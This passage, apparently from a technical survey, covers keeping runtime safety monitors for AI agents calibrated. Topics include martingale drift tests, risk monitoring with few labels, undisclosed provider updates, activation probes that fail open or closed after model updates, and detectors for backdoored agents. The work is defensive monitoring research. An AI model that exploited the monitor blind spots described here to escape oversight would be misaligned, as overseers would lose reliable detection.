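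Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, place their bets with a small neural network that tries to tell newer samples from older ones. If the two come from the same distribution, no network can do better than a coin toss. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were correct, the martingale is

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

Each correct guess multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. The two factors average to 1, so the bet is fair. Thirteen correct guesses in a row take it past 100.

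The formula also implies that the network has to be right more than 62% of the time for $M_n$ to grow in the long run. A shift too subtle for the network to reach that accuracy will probably never trigger an alert, though smaller bets would lower the threshold. Hindy and colleagues tested large shifts in a flight simulator, where an aircraft taxied along a runway using a camera. They either added noise to the images or moved the aircraft to a new airport. Over 100 trials, alerts came after an average of 15 samples for the noise and 22 for the new airport, compared with 38 and 63 for an older martingale method. Neither method raised an alert when nothing had changed.

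To find out what had changed, Hindy and colleagues ran several martingales side by side on different parts of the system. One tracked the camera images, which degrade when a sensor fails. Another tracked the aircraft's deviations from the centreline, which change at a new airport. In another test, they added a third for brightness. The table gives the average number of samples before each raised an alert.

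| Actual change | Sensor martingale | Environment martingale | Brightness martingale | Matching martingale came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sensor degradation | 15.5 | 26.2 | no alert | 100% |
| new environment | 22.7 | 16.4 | no alert | 100% |
| brightness | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

The sensor and environment martingales both raised an alert under every change, so an alert alone doesn't identify the cause. The order of the alerts identifies it, at least for changes that someone has anticipated and built a martingale for.

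How well the repair worked depended heavily on diagnosing the cause correctly. Sensor degradation raised the squared error of the aircraft's position estimates from 0.17 to 0.885. Replacing the sensor reduced it to 0.175, while retraining the model on all the data reduced it only to 0.549. At the new airport, replacing the sensor hardly helped.

For the purchasing agent, one martingale could track the employees' requests, another the suppliers' messages and a third the agent's tool calls. If the requests change first, the likely cause is a change in the tasks. If only the tool calls change, the model is the likely cause. Nobody has shown that the order of changes identifies the cause as reliably for language-model agents as it did for the aircraft, and a supplier's new sales bot would soon affect the tool calls as well. The 1% limit applies to each martingale separately, so three of them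 could raise the chance of a false alert to as much as 3%.

These martingales are slow to detect a shift that comes late, which the simulator tests would not reveal because their shift came early. When nothing changes, the network is right half the time and $M_n$ shrinks. After 100 uneventful episodes it will typically be around 0.000006, and it would then take 44 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, compared with 13 from a starting value of 1. Restarting the martingale at 1 every so often fixes this, but each restart brings another 1% chance of a false alert. Hybrid methods put a martingale's bets into a cumulative sum, which restarts itself whenever the accumulated evidence of a change falls to zero.

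### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

Cumulative sums and martingales can detect that the data have changed, but not whether the change did any harm. Finding that out requires checking whether the system's decisions were right, which usually means paying people to label them. Prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method from Zhang and colleagues, combines a few human labels with many labels from another model.

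The method follows a system's *risk*, its average loss on a scale from 0 to 1. For a runtime monitor, the loss could be 1 when its verdict on an episode is wrong and 0 when it is right. In each period, people label $n$ cases and a labelling model labels those and $N$ others. The risk estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde\ell_j}_{\text{loss by model labels}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - \tilde\ell_i)}_{\text{correction}},$$

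where $\ell$ is the loss according to the human label and $\tilde\ell$ is the loss according to the model's label.

Suppose the monitor was wrong on 6% of 1,000 episodes, judged by the labelling model's labels. On 50 other episodes, it was wrong four times by the model's labels and five times by human labels, so the model understates the error rate by about two percentage points and the corrected estimate is 8%. A poor labelling model makes this estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. The full method gives the model's labels less weight when they agree badly with the human ones.

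The method then averages these estimates over all periods since the start. It raises an alarm at time $t$ only if

$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

Here $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the average risk so far, $U_0$ is an upper bound on the risk at the outset, and $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The condition is met only if the increase exceeds the tolerance even when the starting risk is set to its upper bound and the average risk so far to its lower bound. The lower bound holds at all times at once, so the operator can check it as often as needed.

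Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per time step. In an image-classification test, they gradually added noise until the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method that used only the human labels. A method that used no human labels never raised an alarm. In a question-answering test, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200. The risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with the unlabelled cases and 530 without them.

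The extra labels therefore saved 30 or 40 steps out of a delay of roughly 200. A better labelling model helps somewhat, as the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model. These delays are for a total false-alarm allowance of 25%, and an operator who wanted 1% would have to wait longer.

The method averages over the whole past, so a recent decline shows up slowly after a long good record. If the error rate was 5% for 1,000 steps and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 1,000 steps to reach 10%. The operator can avoid this by starting a new average after each successful review. The overall error rate also changes little when the monitor misses more attacks, because attacks are rare. If 1% of episodes are harmful, a fall in detection from 75% to 50% raises the error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point. Tracking missed attacks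 therefore requires a separate risk estimate from harmful cases alone, and labelled harmful cases are usually the hardest to get.

### Why harmless changes raise alarms

A test for any shift checks whether two distributions are identical, and in a working business they never stay identical for long. With enough data, the test will detect even a trivial difference. For example, an ordinary significance test on about 80,000 episodes will usually detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. That is one extra false alarm per thousand episodes, too small an increase to justify rebuilding a baseline.

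Some changes are even desirable. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A chart with fixed limits, set on steps 100 to 300, later raised repeated alarms although the agents were doing what they should. With limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps, the system stayed mostly within bounds. Moving limits would also adjust to a gradual, harmful change.

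Measures of a model's internal state have the same problem. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained models on medical advice and read a signal for power-seeking from their activations. Training on correct advice moved the signal about twice as far as then adding harmful advice did, although the model trained on correct advice did not give more self-interested answers. An activation probe might well raise an alarm after either kind of training.

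Operators can sensibly use the sensitive, label-free tests to decide when to investigate, and act only if measured harm exceeds a set tolerance. An alert from a cumulative sum or martingale test would prompt the operator to label a sample of recent episodes. The alert alone wouldn't justify a new threshold, because the right repair depends on what has changed.

### Replaying old and new inputs

When both the model and the inputs may have changed, the operator can separate their effects by running old and new inputs through the old and new models. The monitor and its threshold stay the same throughout. Suppose the purchasing agent's alarm rate has risen from 1% to 5%, and replays of benign episodes give these rates:

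| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| New inputs | 1.2% | 5.0% |

Switching to the new model adds 3 percentage points on the old inputs and 3.8 on the new ones. Switching to the new inputs adds 0.2 points with the old model and 1 with the new one. Averaged over the two orders of switching, the model accounts for 3.4 points of the 4-point total increase, so the operator should start with the model.

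Small differences in such a table may be noise. With 1,000 episodes in each cell, the counts are 10, 40, 12 and 50 alarms. The gap between 10 and 40 is about four times its standard error, but the gap between 10 and 12 could easily be chance. Rerunning the old inputs through the old model is an easy way to see how much the rates vary when nothing has changed.

The grid also helps distinguish a shift in scores from an increase in attacks, which an alarm count alone can't do. This matters because in practice nobody knows for certain that the new inputs are benign. If attacks had caused the rise, the old inputs would still produce about 1% alarms with the new model, and the new inputs would probably produce more with either model. In the table above, the rate quadruples on stored inputs that predate any new attack, so new attacks can't explain that increase.

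Replaying an agent is harder than replaying a chatbot. The replay must not pay a supplier twice, so the software has to return stored tool responses instead of calling the real payment service. A changed model may also make a tool call that the old one never made, for which there is no stored response. One option is to give both models the same recorded history and compare only their next actions. This is safe and needs few resources, but it misses changes that build up over several steps. The alternative is to let the agent act freely in a simulated shop, but the results are only as good as the simulation.

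Replaying a sample of episodes after an alert also takes less computation than replaying every episode as it happens. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for finding which stored memory has misled an agent, rules out live replay because it would mean re-running the agent and its tools once for every suspect memory. Instead, it does the replays in advance and trains a model to predict their results.

The same approach works for co-players. Suppose the firm has updated its agent and the supplier has replaced its sales bot. If restoring the old bot lowers the alarm rate from 5% to 1.2%, while restoring the old agent model lowers it only to 4.8%, the new bot is the likely cause. Three components that may have changed give eight combinations of old and new versions, and four give sixteen, so it makes sense to start by restoring one component at a time.

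This shortcut can fail when either of two changes is enough to cause the alarms. Restoring only the old bot or only the old model then makes no difference, so an operator might wrongly rule out both. The operator can avoid this mistake by doing one more run with every old component restored. If the alarm rate returns to 1%, the cause is among the components, and the operator should restore them in pairs.

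The firm will rarely have a copy of the supplier's old bot. It can replay the bot's old messages, but these don't react to new offers, so the negotiation stops making sense once the firm's agent responds differently than it did in the original negotiation. A stand-in built to imitate the old bot would react, but it might differ from the old bot in ways that affect the alarm rate. For opponents that switch between known strategies, some tests can also detect the switch from their moves during play.

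Sometimes the monitor itself has changed. Many monitors use a language model to judge the agent's behaviour, and if the provider updates that model, the scores change while the agent stays the same. Li's solution is an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. The product can't affect these items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge.

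Li runs one martingale-style test on the anchors and another on the live traffic. If the anchor test raises an alert before the live test, or within a set number of items after it, Li concludes that the judge has changed. This waiting period is necessary because a changed judge also distorts the live scores and may set off the live test first. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced one version of the judge with another. With a waiting period of 300 items, it did so in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the judge a stricter prompt. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method identifies only the judge change, so the operator has to fix the judge and test the product again.

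The operator of a runtime monitor can do the same by storing a few hundred finished episodes and having the current monitor score them again every day. The episodes are fixed, so if their scores change, the cause is something other than the agent.

### Updates that nobody announced

The replay grid is useful only if the operator knows there is a new model. When a provider announces an update, the operator can estimate the new alarm rate on stored benign cases before switching, without waiting for any of these tests. But providers also change model weights, safety policies and serving systems without changing the model's address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that the model described in a firm's compliance documents may then differ from the one its customers are using.

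Such changes seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. Each check requested a single word fragment and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. The study reported a change only when its statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive, even for models with public weights. The exact number of updates is uncertain because there was no independent record of them.

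These checks cost about 14 cents a year per service, so an operator has little reason not to run them, but they require a provider that reveals probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. It searches for prompts that get different answers when repeated, because even a slight change to the model will alter how often each answer appears.

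Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a case in which an identical protocol gave opposite results a month apart. An agent chose among 11 styles of prompt, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those from a standard style. Styles that won gained weight. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual ones, and measured this with a coupling coefficient,

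$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert w_{T \to V} - w_V \rVert}{\lVert w_V \rVert}.$$

Here $w_V$ denotes the final weights after training on visual tasks alone, and $w_{T \to V}$ denotes those after training on text tasks and then visual tasks. A coefficient of zero means that the earlier text training had no lasting effect on the weights.

In May 2026 the coefficient averaged 1.176 over eight runs, with none below 0.73. In June, with the same protocol and model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu says the only plausible explanation is an unannounced update to GPT-4o.

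A later result in the same paper weakens that inference. On 27 June, Liu reran the comparison under the same model name but through a different access service, and strong coupling returned, averaging 1.254 over five runs. Both earlier batches had gone through another service, which may have changed how it handled the requests. A software fault is also possible. Exact zeros in every run are odd for a procedure that picks its prompt styles at random, and Liu discarded another GPT-4o result as a data artefact because its values were also zero. An operator in the same position should log the access service as well as the model name.

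Before blaming an update, the operator also has to know how much the results vary when the model stays the same. Kaplan's disposition-drift instrument is designed around this question. It measures changes in a model's tendencies, such as turning down resources it doesn't need or accepting being shut down. For each of these two, the instrument has 30 questions, each in six wordings. A third set contains 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model classifies the answers, and drift is the change in the share it classes as aligned.

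In the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so a 95% confidence interval should exclude zero for about 2 of the 40. It excluded zero for 2 configurations on self-interest, 1 on accepting oversight and none on harmful requests. The two rounds on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so someone who had run each version once and skipped the confidence intervals could easily have reported a 3-point drift in an unchanged model.

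Kaplan also calculates the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this drift is about 3 points in a model that reasons before answering and gives the aligned answer about 95% of the time. It is 6.5 to 11 points for models with more variable answers, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. Halving any of these figures takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would barely help, because most of the noise comes from the models' randomness.

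The instrument missed a large change when the tested model reasoned before answering. Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three-quarters of which was harmful. With reasoning on, its self-interest score was 1.2 points below that of a model trained on correct advice, well within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30.4 points lower. An operator should test for drift in both modes, especially if the deployed agent sometimes skips reasoning to save money.

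Kaplan produced all this drift by deliberate training and did not test any provider's updates. The study does show that an unchanged model can appear to have been updated, because the model's scores differed by up to about 3 points from one server to another, as much as the smallest drift the instrument can reliably detect. Customers who use a model through a provider's service usually can't choose the server, so they should repeat the test on several days before concluding that the model has changed.

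## Recalibrating after the agent's model is updated

Once an operator has traced a stale baseline to a new model, the repair depends on the monitor's input. An activation probe may score the same prompt differently under the new model, so the operator can measure the change by running stored prompts through that model. A monitor that scores behaviour will give a stored episode the same score as before, so the operator needs fresh episodes from the new model to measure any change.

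### Training and freezing a probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns every word fragment into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. To build their probes, Shire and Kim ran 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, through a model and averaged one layer's activations over each prompt. They standardised each number by subtracting its mean over the training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then learned to separate the two groups. The score of a prompt $x$ is

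$$s(x) = w \cdot z(x) + b,$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of standardised activations, $w$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Shire and Kim used the layer that worked best on prompts held out from training, and set the threshold so that at most 1% of a separate group of benign prompts reached it.

A frozen probe keeps its weights, constant, means, standard deviations, layer and threshold when the model changes. Only the activations are new. If an update changes the standardised activations of benign prompts by $d$ on average, their mean score changes by

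$$w \cdot d = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $d$ and $w$. The mean score stays put only if the change is at right angles to the probe's weights, and nothing in the training of a language model ensures that it will be.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so almost none of a typical change in activations lies along a probe's direction. The small part that does can still cause errors because the whole change is so large. Shire and Kim trained two copies of the model Mistral 7B for 25 steps each, one on general instructions and the other on safety data. In the general copy, benign activations moved by 29 standard deviations, but only about −0.04 along the probe's direction (a cosine of −0.001). In the safety copy, they moved by 51 standard deviations, with about 2.1 along the probe's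 direction (a cosine of 0.041). In the worst layer, the false-positive rate rose to 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training.

Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. This explanation is tentative because they trained each copy only once. If it is right, an update meant to make an agent safer is especially likely to cause false alarms from its monitor. The damage was greatest after 25 steps of training and smaller after 400, so the length of training was a poor guide to it.

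### How updates affect ranking

Duan tested whether frozen probes still rank harmful cases above benign ones after common kinds of model update. He used two models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and four monitors, which looked for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests that a model should refuse. Duan applied up to twelve updates to each model and tested probes at six layers, training each probe five times on different samples. Some versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

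The updates were *quantization* and *fine-tuning*. Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, here with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantized model.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
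|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, basic 8-bit and 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization is meant to preserve a model's outputs, and it evidently preserves most of the activations too, whereas fine-tuning is not meant to preserve outputs. The two LoRA rows are nearly identical because they contain the same updates served in different ways, so the table holds less independent evidence than the number of cells suggests. All the fine-tuning results come from three LoRA datasets and one QLoRA dataset applied to two models.

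QLoRA looks worst, but some of the difference may come from the training data. Duan trained it only on safety data, whereas the LoRA rows also include general instructions and privacy training. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports a similar test on two Qwen models, with both kinds of update trained on the same refusal data, and finds no consistent gap between them.

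Results varied as much between monitors as between updates. Duan found large drops in 57% of cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Some of the fine-tuning trained the models to rewrite text containing personal data, which may have changed the activations that the personal-data probe used. But safety training barely affected the refusal probe, so retraining a behaviour doesn't always degrade the probe that detects it.

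A small drop in AUROC can also hide a larger loss of detection at the thresholds operators use. The median high-stakes cell lost 0.014 of AUROC but 12 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate. That loss is measured with the threshold already set to give exactly 1% on the new model, so resetting the threshold would not recover it. The 12-point figure is rough because Duan had at most about 150 benign test prompts for most monitors, and 1% of those is one or two prompts.

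Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells. The median new probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so most of the signal had typically survived the update.

Duan also found a repair that takes less work, *label-free realignment*. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a linear map $A$ that turns the new model's activations for each prompt $x$, $h_{\text{new}}(x)$, into approximations of the old model's. The frozen probe then scores $A h_{\text{new}}(x)$. In this test, 111 of 216 cells needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. As a check, Duan fitted maps to mismatched pairs of prompts, and these maps made the probes much worse.

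A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. This was a low bar, since a probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.60 could have passed at 0.71. But realignment returned privacy probes to about their original AUROC (0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment), and harmfulness probes also returned to their original level.

### How updates affect the false-positive rate

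Shire and Kim measured how many benign prompts a probe flags if the operator keeps the old threshold after a model update, a question Duan does not address. They tested 16 public updates, two of them with two datasets each, for a total of 18 combinations of update and dataset. The table shows some of these combinations, all with thresholds set for a 1% false-positive rate.

| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
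|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.3 | 77% | 84% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 | 73% | 74% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

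The first row shows the update that raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier in that row is 17.4 rather than 15 because Shire and Kim averaged the ratio over many random splits of the data.

The last row is the more dangerous case. The probe flagged about one-eighteenth as many benign prompts as before, but detection also fell from 0.738 to 0.365. An operator would have seen fewer false alarms and an AUROC of 0.973, which both suggest that the probe is working well.

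None of the 18 cells is stale by Duan's criteria, which require AUROC to fall by 0.05 or end below 0.70. The largest fall was 0.0058. This doesn't contradict Shire and Kim, who measured how many prompts score above a fixed threshold. Duan measured whether harmful prompts still tend to score above benign ones, and a probe can pass either test and fail the other.

The two studies disagree on how much an update worsens ranking. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral with LoRA, the median fall in AUROC over nine runs was about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure for LoRA. Bakker and Louizos measured average falls of 0.05 to 0.10 for ordinary probes. The studies used different models, data and ways of reading a prompt, and nobody has worked out which of these differences matters. An operator therefore can't assume from Shire and Kim's results that an update will leave ranking nearly intact.

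The overall count of failures in Shire and Kim's study includes updates that few operators would make under a running monitor. In the first nine cells, the probe failed closed eight times, but most of those updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into an instruct model, which follows requests. In the other nine cells, the probe failed closed twice and open once, and one of those three failures also began with a base model. That leaves two failures among eight updates from one instruct model to another, which is probably the better guide for an operator who expects a routine new version.

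It is hard to predict whether a probe will fail open or closed after an update. When Shire and Kim built probes that read only the last position of the prompt instead of averaging over the user's message, the Llama instruct update made the probe fail open rather than closed. They also chose a new layer for those probes, so the change of position may not be the whole reason. Loosening the threshold target from 1% to 5% reduced the number of failures from eleven of the 18 cells to six.

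### Estimating the new false-positive rate

An operator can estimate the damage from stored benign prompts without labelling anything new. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it. The threshold $T$ stays where it was. The share of benign scores above it is then

$$\text{FPR}_{\text{new}} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - \mu_1}{\sigma_1}\right).$$

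In the earlier made-up example, benign scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.326 gave a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update raises the mean by 0.5 and multiplies the standard deviation by 1.2, the threshold is now only $(2.326 - 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52$ standard deviations above the mean, and the false-positive rate rises to about 6.4%. The higher mean alone would give 3.4%, and the larger standard deviation alone 2.6%. The combined increase is greater than the sum of the two separate increases because the density of scores rises steeply from the tail towards the mean.

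Shire and Kim call their version the *estimated-rate check*. It divides the estimated new rate by the rate that the same formula gives for the old scores, and raises a flag if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example, the ratio is 6.4. They tested the check on 156 combinations of update and layer, counting a combination as damaged if its actual false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

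| Check after the update | Damaged combinations flagged | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or ended below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of alarms on stored benign prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference between old and new scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two whole distributions. It caught the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the harmless updates, for the same reason that general shift tests raise false alarms on live traffic.

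Counting alarms directly worked as well as the estimate and is easier to explain, so an operator with thousands of stored prompts may as well count. The estimate is more useful when there are few prompts. At a 1% target, 100 benign prompts should produce about one alarm, and one more or fewer is almost no evidence about the true rate. The estimate instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all 100 scores.

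The formula assumes that the scores are roughly normal far out in the tail, where there are few records to test this. Shire and Kim avoided this assumption in a related calculation that shifts and stretches the actual old scores to match the new mean and spread. In 63 combinations from the second group of updates, this calculation came within a factor of 1.5 of the change in the false-positive rate in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% when the scores were shifted but not stretched. Among the 22 combinations in which the rate had actually changed, the figures were 77% and 41%, so an operator who corrects only the mean will often misestimate the change.

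Testing on benign prompts doesn't measure detection. Suppose the update in the example lowers all scores by 0.5 and makes both groups 1.2 times as spread out. The false-positive rate is then 0.93%, which looks healthy, but detection has fallen from 75% to 56%. The lower mean and wider spread roughly cancel out for benign prompts but not for harmful ones. Anyone who still has the labelled harmful prompts from the original training should also run them through the new model.

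### Repairing a probe

The table compares several repairs that Shire and Kim tried on the first nine cells. Each repair keeps the probe's weights and uses no new labels.

| Repair | False-positive rate afterwards, relative to target |
|---|---|
| None | up to 15 times |
| New threshold from stored benign prompts | 0.98 to 1.02 times |
| New threshold from live traffic, with 1% harmful before and after | 0.98 to 1.09 times |
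| Restandardisation on the half-harmful training prompts | 1.01 to 1.71 times |
| Restandardisation on traffic that is 1% harmful | 4.7 to 24 times |
| Realignment by rotation | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 cells |
| Realignment by regression | off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 cells |

Re-setting the threshold is the simplest repair and gave the most accurate false-positive rate. The operator runs the stored benign prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe, and picks the threshold that 1% of them reach. Shire and Kim used 1,000 prompts. If the prompts come from the same population as live benign traffic, the new scores are exchangeable with future ones, and the conformal rule can restore the guarantee that the update broke. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because the old scores are useless, and must make sure that nobody has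 added harmful prompts to the set.

Setting a new threshold restores the false-positive rate, but the resulting detection rate depends on the new model. After the first Mistral update, the probe detected 79% of harmful prompts but also flagged 15% of benign ones. With the new threshold, it detected 35%, slightly less than the 40% it detected before the update. Operators who don't expect the drop from 79% may mistake the recalibration for a fault.

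*Restandardisation* keeps the old threshold and recalculates the means and standard deviations used to standardise the activations. It works only if the new prompts contain the same share of harmful prompts as the original training set. The original set was half harmful, which put the probe's zero point midway between the harmful and benign groups. If the operator recalculates the means on benign traffic, the zero point moves to the centre of the benign group, and every benign prompt appears to have moved halfway towards the harmful group. In the made-up example, where the groups are 3 apart, this adds 1.5 to every score, and 20% of benign prompts then exceed the threshold. On mostly benign traffic, restandardisation was worse than no repair in eight of the nine cells.

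Realignment can restore the ranking of scores and still leave the alarm rate wrong. One way to fit the map is ridge regression, which predicts the old activations from the new ones. The predictions vary less than the actual old activations because they leave out variation the regression can't explain. If this moves every score 10% closer to the benign mean, the scores keep their order and AUROC doesn't change. But the old threshold is now 2.58 standard deviations above the benign mean instead of 2.33, so the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.49% and detection drops from 75% to 66%.

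Shrinkage may be only part of the explanation. In Shire and Kim's tests, a map that only rotates the activations, and so does not shrink them, did better than the regression. Over all 27 sets of results, including later updates and their own fine-tunes, the rotation missed the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 and the regression in all 27. However, a prediction they had registered about the amount of shrinkage was wrong. Whatever the cause, an operator who uses realignment to restore a probe's ranking should then re-set the threshold on realigned benign scores.

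Retraining the probe is the most thorough repair, and it may take less work than it seems. If the labels describe the prompts, such as whether a request is harmful, they remain valid for any model, and the operator only has to run the old training prompts through the new model. Someone has to collect and label new examples if the labels describe what the model did, such as whether it followed a planted instruction. Either way, the new probe needs a new threshold, set on prompts that were not used to train it.

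### Probes that compare prompts with anchors

Bakker and Louizos try to make probes less dependent on a particular model in the first place. They choose a few hundred prompts as *anchors* and describe each new input by how far its activations are from those of each anchor. The distance between an input's activations $u$ and an anchor's activations $a_i$ is the angle

$$r_i = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot a_i}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert a_i \rVert}\right).$$

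With 300 anchors, the probe's input is 300 angles instead of several thousand activations. In the main version, $u$ and $a_i$ combine the activations of several layers into one list, so the builder doesn't have to choose a layer.

After refusal training on 256 or 512 examples, average AUROC on Qwen2.5 7B fell by 0.048 to 0.081 for ordinary probes and by 0.001 to 0.012 for anchored probes. On Qwen2.5 3B, it fell by 0.080 to 0.098 for ordinary probes and by 0.033 to 0.042 for anchored probes. Some of the anchored probes' advantage may come from combining layers rather than from using angles. The ordinary probes each used one layer, and single-layer anchored probes lost more AUROC than ordinary probes in every test on the 7B model.

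Running the anchors through the updated model too, so that they move together with the new inputs, did not reliably help. On the smaller model, after training on 512 examples with LoRA, the anchored probes lost 0.036 AUROC with the original anchor activations and 0.065 with new ones. The operator should therefore store the anchors' original activations and test any replacement before using it. These results cover only AUROC, so the threshold needs the same check as with an ordinary probe.

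Anchors are also useful when the operator switches to a different model. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the new model's activation lists have a different length, so the old probe can't take them as input. An anchored probe always takes the same number of angles. In Bakker and Louizos's tests of unsafe responses to one set of prompts, anchored probes had an average AUROC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 when moved to another. The second figure uses the source probes that had transferred best among the other models.

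Some transfers failed completely. Probes trained to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics problem reached an AUROC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787. Losses were also greater at a low false-positive rate. Where the mathematics probes did transfer, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.780, but the share of correct solutions identified at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 49% to 39%. An operator could use an anchored probe as a stopgap on a new model while collecting labels to train a better probe.

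### Monitors that read behaviour

A monitor that reads tool calls can run unchanged on any model, but the evidence is mixed on whether it stays accurate. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) describes detectors for agents with a hidden malicious behaviour. Each detector was trained on traces from one language model and tested on traces from six. Accuracy averaged 92.7% on the detector's own model and 49.2% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. The best transfer, between two OpenAI models, reached 54%. A detector that took into account which model had produced the trace reached 90.6%.

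A detector's accuracy can fall to near 50% even if the signal remains. If half of the traces are malicious, a detector that flags everything or nothing is right half the time. This could happen because the new model's scores all fall on one side of the old threshold, in which case a new threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy. An AUROC for each pair of models would show whether the signal was lost. In Dubey's experiment, where a monitor moved from Qwen to Llama, the AUROC was also close to chance, so a new threshold would not have helped.

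*OpenClawBench* (2026) gives a much better result. Its detector is a language model fine-tuned to find anomalies in how agents carry out tasks. In one test, it was trained on traces from five agent models and tested on 455 traces from a sixth, GPT-OSS 20B. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.767, compared with 0.793 when the training data included traces from that model. It flagged 16.0% of the traces, the same share that the labels marked as anomalous.

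The detector flagged as many traces as there were true anomalies, so its precision and detection rate both equal its F1 score. This means it found about 56 of 73 anomalies and raised about 17 false alarms among 382 normal traces, a false-positive rate of roughly 4.5%. That rate may be acceptable for research but too high for a firm with thousands of orders a day. The result comes from a single training run on controlled tool tasks.

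The difference may come from training on five models instead of one, because a detector trained on several styles of normal work is less likely to treat one style as the only normal one. This is a guess, since the two studies also differ in their tasks, detectors and types of anomaly. Still, an operator who expects frequent model changes risks little by including several models in the reference set from the start.

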